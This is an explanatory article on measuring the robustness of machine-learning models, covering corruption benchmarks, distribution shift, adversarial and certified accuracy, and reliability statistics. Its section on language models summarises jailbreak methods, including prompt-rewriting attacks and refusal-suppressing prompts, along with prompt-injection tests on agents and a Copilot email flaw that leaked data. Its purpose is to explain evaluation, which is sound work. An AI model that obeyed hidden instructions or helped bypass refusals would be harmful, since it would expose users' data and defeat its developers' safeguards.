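A common corruption is a change such as blur or fog that makes an image worse without changing what it shows. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, simulated weather, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression.

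The tester takes a model that has not trained on these corruptions and records its error rate for every type and severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the tester divides by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as a fixed reference. For corruption type c, the corruption error is:

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + … + A(c,5)]

E(c,s) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(c,s) is AlexNet's. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually given as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100. If a model is wrong on 40% of foggy images where AlexNet is wrong on 80%, its corruption error for fog is 50. If it is wrong on 30% of brightened images where AlexNet is wrong on 50%, its corruption error for brightness is 60. The model therefore scores better on fog, although it makes more mistakes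 there.

A low mCE is evidence that a model makes fewer errors than its rivals, on average, on these corruptions. It doesn't show how many errors the model makes, so *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error beside the mCE. The paper also mentions that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so small differences between published scores may mean little.

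A model can also achieve a low mCE simply by being more accurate on everything. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's error on clean images before dividing:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(c,s) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(c,s) − A(clean)]

Both sums run over the five severities. From AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in *relative* corruption robustness between the two generations. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mostly because they made fewer mistakes in general.

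The mCE gives each of the 15 corruption types the same weight, although an eye clinic takes dim photographs every day and never takes photographs with snow in them. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes how a benchmark gives too much weight to one kind of robustness when several of its corruptions overlap, meaning that models that withstand one also tend to withstand the others. The three kinds of noise alone make up a fifth of the mCE. The clinic would do better to weight error rates by how often each condition occurs. If 60% of its photographs are clear, 30% dim and 10% blurred, and the classifier's error rates on them are 8%, 15% and 20%, the expected error is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 11.3%.

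*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predictions for the same image before and after a change to the image, in order to count the changed answers that an average does not show. Let h be the share of images that go from right to wrong, r the share that go from wrong to right, and w the share that go from one wrong answer to another. The loss of accuracy is h − r, but the share of images with a new answer is h + r + w. If h is 10%, r is 8% and w is 3%, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points while 21% of the answers change.

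An answer can also stay right while the model's confidence drops below the system's acceptance threshold. Accuracy doesn't change, but the clinic has to retake the photograph.

ImageNet-C is still a standard test set. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), for example, uses it to study whether one can tell a model's correct predictions from its mistakes.

### Accuracy on newly collected data

To measure robustness to natural distribution shift, the tester collects unmodified images from a different source and measures accuracy again. One example is ImageNetV2, a second test set whose makers followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), most ImageNet models are about 12 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, while humans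 do equally well on both.

Robustness can be measured by the drop in accuracy on new data or by the accuracy after the drop, but the two measures can favour different models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of model A, which falls from 80% to 75%, and model B, which falls from 90% to 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the new data, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust, because B's result is low for a model that started at 90%.

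Their measure, *effective robustness*, is the accuracy a model has on the shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the predicted value of acc₂. To obtain β, the tester measures many ordinary models on both sets and fits a line to the results. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains that the results follow a straight line only after the tester converts each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a) − ln(1 − a), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

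Suppose the line for some shift is logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.7. It predicts 66.5% accuracy under the shift for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 80%, and 81.7% for one with 90%. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 66.5 = 8.5 points, and model B's is 76 − 81.7 = −5.7 points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most techniques designed to increase robustness gave no improvement beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, which exceeded the predicted accuracy by about 1 to 2 points on the dataset shifts. More of the same data doesn't seem to be enough, because *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* reports that changing only the size of the training set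 doesn't change this margin, known as effective robustness.

A model with high effective robustness loses less accuracy than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, but it may still perform poorly. On a test with neighbouring video frames, models trained against attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among those that used the ResNet-50 design, accuracy on the hardest frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in acc₂ that a technique causes. A clinic that looked only at effective robustness could buy a classifier that misses more patients than one with a lower score.

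The result also depends on the choice of ordinary test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the usual measure relies on only one. For a model trained on photographs from the web, ImageNet may already be a distribution shift, which would make a line fitted to ImageNet-trained models a doubtful baseline.

Researchers also define "effective robustness" in different ways. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as acc₂ divided by acc₁, the fraction of ordinary accuracy that a model keeps. Two models exactly on the invented line above both score zero by Taori and colleagues' definition, but 83% and 91% by this one. A supplier who says a classifier "retains 92%" of its accuracy is using the ratio.

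Artificial corruptions are much easier to produce than new data, but Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. Wei and colleagues found a more useful connection for individual images. They took images that a classifier got right and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class after artificial corruption. They then tested the classifier on physical copies, made by photographing the images on a screen or on paper. Across 44 classifiers, the fifth of the images with the lowest average probability contained 67% of the failures on mildly altered screen copies and 45% of those on mildly altered paper copies. When the images were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the clean image instead, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%. A random fifth would contain about 20%.

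Artificial changes may thus be a fair guide to which photographs a model will get wrong, even if they are a poor guide to which model is more robust. A clinic with time to rephotograph only 100 of 500 patients could use them to pick the patients whose photographs seem most likely to cause errors, and so find weaknesses quickly. But the failure rate among those 100 would not be a sound estimate for all 500, because the clinic chose the hard cases.

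Other test sets also contain hard cases by design. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only natural photographs that one particular ResNet-50 model misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models. An accuracy of 30% on ImageNet-A may be respectable, and it doesn't mean that the model would fail on 70% of natural photographs in general.

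A developer without data from a second clinic can still create a shift within one dataset. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026), which tests models for microscope images of tissue, splits a dataset into deliberately dissimilar parts and measures how performance changes between them. It also finds that robustness is only weakly related to parameter count, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.55, so buyers still need a robustness test even when they know a model's size.

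All these accuracy figures require correct answers for the new data, which a clinic may not have for months. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) propose a metric called posterior agreement that can be computed without those answers, and report that it distinguishes between models better than accuracy-based metrics do. But without correct answers, no metric can establish that a stable diagnosis is correct.

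### Accuracy under the worst small change

Corruption tests and new data measure performance under changes that nobody aimed at the model. Robust accuracy concerns the worst change within a limit. It is the share of test images x, with correct answer y, for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and ε is the largest size the tester allows. An image counts only if no permitted change makes the answer wrong.

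Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, describe three common ways to measure the size of an attacker's change. L0 is the number of values that change, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker alters three colour values by 3, 4 and 0 grey levels, L0 is 2, L2 is 5 and L∞ is 4. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so "L∞ with ε = 8/255" lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 levels.

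Testers can't try every permitted change to an image, so they run attacks, which search for a change that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. They usually use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image passes only if the classifier gets the unchanged image right and all four attacks fail. A successful attack proves that the classifier isn't robust on that image, but a better attack might still succeed on an image that passed, so the share of images that pass is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

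Proofs give the other bound, a lower one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists, from conservative methods, which either prove that none exists or reach no conclusion. Exact methods had not worked on large networks at the time. Conservative methods may reach no conclusion even when an image is safe, so the share of images that are correctly classified and have a proof, or certificate, can understate the share that are correctly classified and safe.

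Take 1,000 photographs that a tester has both attacked and tried to certify, with the same classifier and the same limit on the change. The attacks fail on 620 photographs, and proofs cover 410 of these. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 photographs then lies between 41% and 62%:

| Photographs | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by a proof | 410 | Robust |
| Attacks fail, but no proof | 210 | Unknown |
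| Wrong from the start, or an attack succeeds | 380 | Not robust |

A supplier who reports "62% robust accuracy" has counted all 210 unknown photographs as robust. Better attacks would lower this upper figure, and better proofs would raise the lower one. The proofs also depend on software, and *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

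Most published scores are upper bounds. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its makers also invite attacks tailored to a particular model, and *RobustBench* explains that this is to stop developers from fitting their defences to the standard test. In late 2020, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard was right on 94.78% of clean images and 0.00% of attacked ones, while the best defended model reached 65.87% under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leaders as of July 2026:

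| Test set | Largest change allowed | Leader's accuracy on clean images | Leader's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8 levels | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These are the best published entries, not the best possible models, since the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The rows are also not comparable with each other. For example, the ImageNet attacker is allowed to change each pixel value by only half as much as the CIFAR-100 attacker.

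The choice of ε, the maximum perturbation size, can matter more than the choice of model. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for one network design and training method at four perturbation sizes. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.95% at one end of the range and 11.48% at the other. A robust accuracy is nearly meaningless unless it is reported with ε and the way perturbation size was measured.

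Robustness figures also depend on the choice of measure. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of attack and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. For example, if a model withstands each of three kinds of attack on 60% of images, its average robustness is 60%, but it might withstand all three on only 35% of images, which is its robustness against an attacker who can choose the attack for each image.

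The leaderboard doesn't show how much accuracy models lose in exchange for robustness. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, and the defended ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100 the average gap was 17.5 points, though for most of those models he had to use the accuracy of a similar design. Bunzel recommends that developers always report the gap. If nobody has a motive to tamper with the clinic's photographs, the clinic would miss more patients in exchange for protection it doesn't need.

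Robust accuracy provides some protection against accidents. If no change within the limit can alter an answer, no random change of that size can either, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that improving a model's worst-case L2 robustness provably makes it more robust to random noise. It also warns that this reasoning fails for natural changes that the usual measures of size describe poorly. If a dim room darkens every pixel value by 20 levels, the change is well outside an 8-level limit, even though a specialist could still read the photograph.

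### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify large networks that other methods of proof could not handle when Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify a photograph, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. The noise added to each colour value follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

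Suppose that f answers "refer" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The certificate is the distance that the photograph can move before "refer" might lose its majority. One can derive it in four steps:

1. An attacker adds a change δ with L2 size r. The cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape, but its centre moves from x to x + δ.
2. The share p is all that the tester knows about f, so the proof has to cover the most unfavourable f with that share. Cohen and colleagues show that this f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "no referral needed" on the side towards which the attacker pushes.
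3. Only the position along δ now matters, and the noise in that direction is normal with standard deviation σ. For "refer" to have share p, the boundary must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse normal of p, is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies.
4. After the push, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) − r away from the centre of the cloud. "Refer" keeps more than half the copies as long as this distance is positive.

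The certified radius is therefore:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. No change smaller than 1.16 in L2 norm can alter g's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. If there are more than two possible answers and the tester also has an upper bound q on the runner-up's share, the formula becomes R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

A radius of 1.16 allows only tiny changes when they are spread across the whole image. The formula uses colour values from 0 to 1, so 1.16 corresponds to about 297 grey levels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 297 / 388, or about 0.76 of a grey level, which nobody would notice. Concentrated changes can be larger. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 permits changing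 100 values by 25 levels each, or a single value from one end of the scale to the other. But darkening every value by 10 levels has an L2 size of about 15, which is about 13 times the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't apply to the clinic's dim room.

The tester can only estimate p. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent answer and another 100,000 to find a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence, so the certificate holds with the same confidence. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same answer, R is only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on their hardware.

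Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images for which g gives the right answer and has a certificate at least that large. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet in 2019:

| Noise (σ) | Ordinary accuracy of g | Certified accuracy | At an L2 radius of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 1 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% | 3 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy, and in a retinal image it might hide the smallest haemorrhages. A wrong answer can also be certified, for example if f classifies a diseased eye as healthy on 99% of the noisy copies. The guarantee applies to g, so it no longer holds if the clinic runs f alone to save time.

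For Gaussian noise, the certified region is always a ball in L2 distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that p alone cannot certify a larger one. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes, and mentions research on the limits of smoothing.

### How often a random change does harm

A clinic that isn't worried about attackers may care less about whether a harmful change exists than about how likely one is. *Probabilistic robustness* is the chance that a change drawn at random leaves the answer right:

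PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn from a stated distribution

To estimate probabilistic robustness, a tester samples many random changes to an input and counts the share after which the model's answer is right. If the model is right on 9,990 of 10,000 randomly altered versions of a photograph, its probabilistic robustness for that photograph is about 99.9%. In a test of robust accuracy, the same photograph counts as a failure because ten of the changes led to wrong answers. Probabilistic robustness is more informative about accidental changes, and robust accuracy is more informative about attackers.

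The share p in randomised smoothing is a number of this kind, with Gaussian noise as the distribution. If a classifier very probably gives the same answer under large random changes to an input, its smoothed version is guaranteed to give that answer under every small change, but the guarantee does not cover the original classifier.

The probability depends on the distribution of image changes used in the test. Gaussian noise can resemble camera noise in low light, but it doesn't resemble the effect of a patient blinking. For the probability to apply to the clinic, the tester needs to know how often its staff move the camera, overexpose the picture or leave dust on the lens, and then reproduce these problems at the same rates.

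Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a variant that does not use the correct answer. They made short sequences in which an image gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways, and counted how often a model's answer changed from one frame to the next. The *flip probability* is the number of changes divided by the number of pairs of neighbouring frames. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 pairs, so three changes give 10%. For random noise, which has no natural order, they compared the model's answer on each noisy frame with its answer on the clean image instead.

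An average score over many photographs doesn't show how the errors are distributed among them. One classifier might be right on 95% of the altered versions of every photograph, while another might be right on all versions of 95% of the photographs and on none of the rest. Both score 95%, but a nurse who retakes a doubtful picture can correct many of the first classifier's mistakes and none of the second's. A report should therefore show how scores vary between photographs.

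### Rewording and attacks on language models

Changing one word in a text can matter more than changing a thousand pixels in an image, so testers measure a language model's stability under rewording by asking it the same question in several ways. Suppose a hospital asks a model 100 medical questions, each in five wordings. The model gets 70 questions right in all five wordings, 20 in four and 10 in none.

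- Its average accuracy is (70 × 5 + 20 × 4) / 500 = 86%.
- Its accuracy under every tested wording is 70%.

The average applies to users whose wording resembles the tester's. The second figure is the counterpart of robust accuracy, and it is again an upper bound because a sixth wording might cause more mistakes. A tester can also record how often two wordings lead to the same answer, which, like flip probability, doesn't require the answer to be right.

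The hard part is deciding which texts mean the same thing. "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" and "Can pregnant women take this drug?" probably mean the same thing, but adding "late" before "pregnancy" can change the correct answer. If a program writes the rewordings, someone has to check them, or the test will count correct changes of answer as errors.

For deliberate attacks the usual figure is the attack success rate. Testers choose a set of targets, such as requests that the model should refuse, and try to make it comply. They can then count in two ways:

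success rate per attempt = successful attempts / all attempts

success rate within k attempts = targets with at least one success in k attempts / all targets

If testers make 20 attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests and succeed 60 times, the success rate per attempt is 60 / 2,000, or 3%. If those successes are spread over 40 different requests, 40% of the requests succeeded at least once within 20 attempts. A developer may prefer to publish the first figure, but the second better describes the chance of success for an attacker who can keep trying, and it grows with the number of attempts.

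Talluri collects success rates for attacks with very different budgets and methods. One attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 60% to 80% of the time with about 20 queries. Another, which uses a model's internal workings to find prompts that suppress refusals, reached 90% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 76% on GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they do show that a success rate depends on the attack as well as the model. Talluri also cites a change of attack method that raised the success rate against one defended model from 2% to 50%. A low rate, like a failed attack on an image, shows only that the attacks tested didn't work.

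Shared benchmarks reduce the variation. HarmBench applies 18 attack methods to 33 models, and JailbreakBench uses a fixed set of 100 harmful behaviours. Results are still comparable only if the tests use the same attack budget and the same rule for what counts as success, since a vague answer to a forbidden question may count in one test and not in another.

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate needs a measure of usefulness beside it. The AgentDojo benchmark measures both for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. GPT-4o completed 69% of its tasks when there was no attack and 45% when there was one. The 24-point drop measures how much the attacks reduced task completion. It isn't an attack success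 rate, because an agent can fail its task without obeying the attacker, or complete the task and also obey the attacker.

In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring the process as well as the outcome, for example by counting how often an agent breaks its constraints. They describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since corrected, that meant a specially written email could leak sensitive data without any action by the user. A test that scored only the quality of Copilot's replies could have missed this flaw.

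### Two models, two rankings

Even within a single benchmark, the choice of metric can decide which model looks better. Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for two older image networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, are an example. Lower is better in every row:

| Metric | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 27.6% | 30.2% | VGG-19 |
| Mean corruption error | 88.9 | 84.7 | ResNet-18 |
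| Corruption error, fog | 75 | 78 | VGG-19 |
| Corruption error, JPEG compression | 94 | 85 | ResNet-18 |

VGG-19 is more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images but has a higher mean corruption error, largely because of pixelated images, on which its corruption error is 102 and ResNet-18's is 80. A buyer with sharp but hazy pictures would have reason to choose VGG-19, while one with heavily compressed pictures would be better off with ResNet-18.

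## How much does a test result say about the model in use?

A robustness score describes the cases a tester has tried, but the clinic will use its classifier on other patients. Suppose the 86% sensitivity with the old camera in the dim room came from a test in which the classifier flagged 86 of 100 patients with retinopathy. In another 100 patients with retinopathy from the same population, it might have flagged 81 or 90. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 91%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The classifier passed the clinic's minimum of 85%, but its true sensitivity in these conditions could be 80%.

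The closer a result is to the minimum, the more cases the clinic needs. If the measured sensitivity were 86%, the clinic would need about 3,300 patients with retinopathy to show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 85%. If one patient in ten has the disease, the clinic would have to photograph about 33,000 people. If the classifier had flagged 92 of the first 100 patients with retinopathy, those 100 would have been enough.

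Calculations like these rest on three assumptions:

- The tested cases resemble the cases in use, both in kind and in proportion.
- The cases are independent, so one failure doesn't make another more likely.
- The model in use is the one that the tester tested.

More test data of the same kind can't establish the first assumption. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, separate two inferences. A model generalises from its training data to the test set, and then people infer that the place of use will resemble the test set. The measured accuracy holds in use only if the second inference is right. The evidence for it is that earlier places of use resembled their test sets, but relying on that evidence is again an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Statistical theory doesn't remove this circularity, because its guarantees already assume some stability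 between the test and the place of use.

Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people should stop claiming that such inferences are reliable and instead use whichever method has the best record so far. They rely on a result by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz about combining m prediction methods, giving more weight to those that have succeeded more often. After n rounds, the combination's success rate is at most 1.78 × √(ln m / n) below that of the best single method. With four ways of predicting whether a classifier will work at a new clinic, the gap is at most 21 percentage points after 100 clinics and 2 points after 10,000. The guarantee is only relative to the best method, so if all four are bad, the combination will be bad too. A clinic probably has no use for the formula, but it can ask the supplier how often earlier predictions about new sites came true.

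### A test with no failures

If a model fails on a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A few failures don't ruin the test, but they make it longer:

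| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The same bound applies to attacks. If 100 attempts of one kind all fail, that kind could still succeed as much as 3% of the time.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what one believed about the model before the test, so it need not be 95%.

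### The same error rates in two towns

Suppose a pedestrian detector for cars misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather, 6% in fog and 20% when the sun shines into the camera. Weighting these errors by how often each condition occurs, as with the clinic's clear, dim and blurred photographs, gives different results in two towns with different weather:

| Condition | Error | Share of use, inland town | Adds to error | Share of use, coastal town | Adds to error |
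|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 90% | 0.90 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Fog | 6% | 8% | 0.48 | 35% | 2.10 |
| Glare | 20% | 2% | 0.40 | 5% | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | | **1.78%** | | **3.70%** |

The coastal town has about twice the error of the other town, although the robustness figures are identical. A test set with equal numbers of clear, foggy and glaring scenes would have given an error of 9%, which is wrong for both towns.

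Reliability engineers call the list of frequencies an operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that users of the same program can experience very different reliability, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Reporting a separate error rate for each condition partly solves this, because each town can weight the rates by its own frequencies. But coastal fog may be thicker than the fog in the test, and then the 6% would be wrong too.

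The frequencies are also estimates. If glare makes up 4% of use in the inland town instead of 2%, and clear weather makes up 88%, the error rises from 1.78% to 2.16%. Conditions missing from the test are harder to account for. If it snows 1% of the time and nobody has tested the detector in snow, the inland error could be anywhere between 1.76% and 2.76%.

Weather labels are a crude way to divide up possible image inputs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, instead divide the input space into many small cells. They estimate how robustly the classifier gives the correct answer within each cell, then weight the cells by the operational profile to get the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong, along with a confidence level. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment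 and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed the method further and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle. They point out that the usual robustness score for a whole network is a plain average over regions around the training examples. A supplier can therefore report an excellent average even if a customer's inputs fall most often into the weak regions.

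### Many attempts at the same thing

A small failure rate per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the chance of at least one failure in n independent inputs as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack on a language model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

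Attempts on the same target are rarely independent. Here are three models, each with an average success rate of 0.1% per attempt, and an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen forbidden request:

| How the weakness is spread | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 0.1% chance per attempt | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 1% chance per attempt, the others none | 10% |
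| One request in 1,000 always works, the others never | 0.1% |

To tell these models apart, a tester has to try each request more than once and report the results for each request separately. The last two models look safer, but an attacker who doesn't care which request succeeds only has to find one that the model handles poorly. An attacker who learns from each refusal may also succeed more than 63% of the time against the first model, because later attempts are then more likely to work than earlier ones.

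Dependence between mistakes also makes a second opinion less useful. Suppose two classifiers each miss 14% of patients with retinopathy. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same patient in about 2% of cases. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs built separately tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each classifier misses 5% of an easy 80% of patients and half of the remaining 20%. Each still misses 14% overall, but if their mistakes are independent within each group, both miss the same patient in 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 5.2% of cases rather than 2%.

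### Test cases that resemble one another

A car camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes. If the pedestrian detector makes no mistakes in that time, this doesn't show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a detector that handles one will usually handle the next.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If the n cases come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then

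effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

ρ is 0 if the cases in a group are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Suppose the 30,000 frames come from 100 separate scenes with 300 frames each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample is 30,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.5), or about 199. The upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 3/199, which is 1.5% instead of 0.01%.

Recording more frames of the same scenes hardly helps. With 600 frames per scene, the effective sample is still about 200, the number of scenes divided by ρ. To increase it, the tester needs new scenes. The tester also can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so a cautious tester would count the 100 scenes as 100 cases and report a bound of 3%.

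Most robustness tests include many altered versions of each original, so they have fewer independent cases than test inputs. Applying fifteen corruptions at five severities to 100 retinal photographs produces 7,500 images, but they still come from 100 patients. The extra images improve the estimate of how each corruption affects the model's results on those photographs, but add much less information about how the model will perform on new patients.

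### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some systems need far lower failure rates than 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft over 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

They ask what an observer with no prior beliefs can conclude after running a system for t₀ hours without a failure. Under a standard model in which failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability that it survives another t hours is

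R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will run for another 1,000 without one. For the system to have an even chance of running for 10⁹ hours without a failure, an observer would first have to watch it do so for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by calculating how long a tester would wait for a failure. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait is about 1.1 million years with one copy under test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

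Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers repaired the program after every failure. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After the 130th, the ratio was 70. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less.

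These papers are about conventional programs, but the statistics don't depend on how a system produces its answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that engineers now have the computing power to simulate enormous numbers of tests, so other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers are correct. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since what a tester can show depends on the system and the evidence available. A developer can run an image classifier on 30 million artificial photographs, but if the program that labels them is wrong once in 10,000, the test can't establish that the classifier's error rate is much lower than that.

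*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this calculation to driverless cars. Its benchmark is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. According to Fortune (2016), no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

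Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since come close to that distance. Quartz (2026) reports that its cars had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had on the same routes. At the RAND benchmark rate, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance and would have about a 9% chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore not be enough to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's fatality rate is lower than that benchmark.

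Measuring more common failures takes much less driving. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reports statistically significant reductions of 94% in crashes that set off an airbag and 86% in crashes with injuries. A typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over those miles, too few to support a separate conclusion about the worst crashes. The operational profile still matters, since the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to Quartz. The definition of a failure also matters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, estimates that only 22% of 736 crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough to report to the police.

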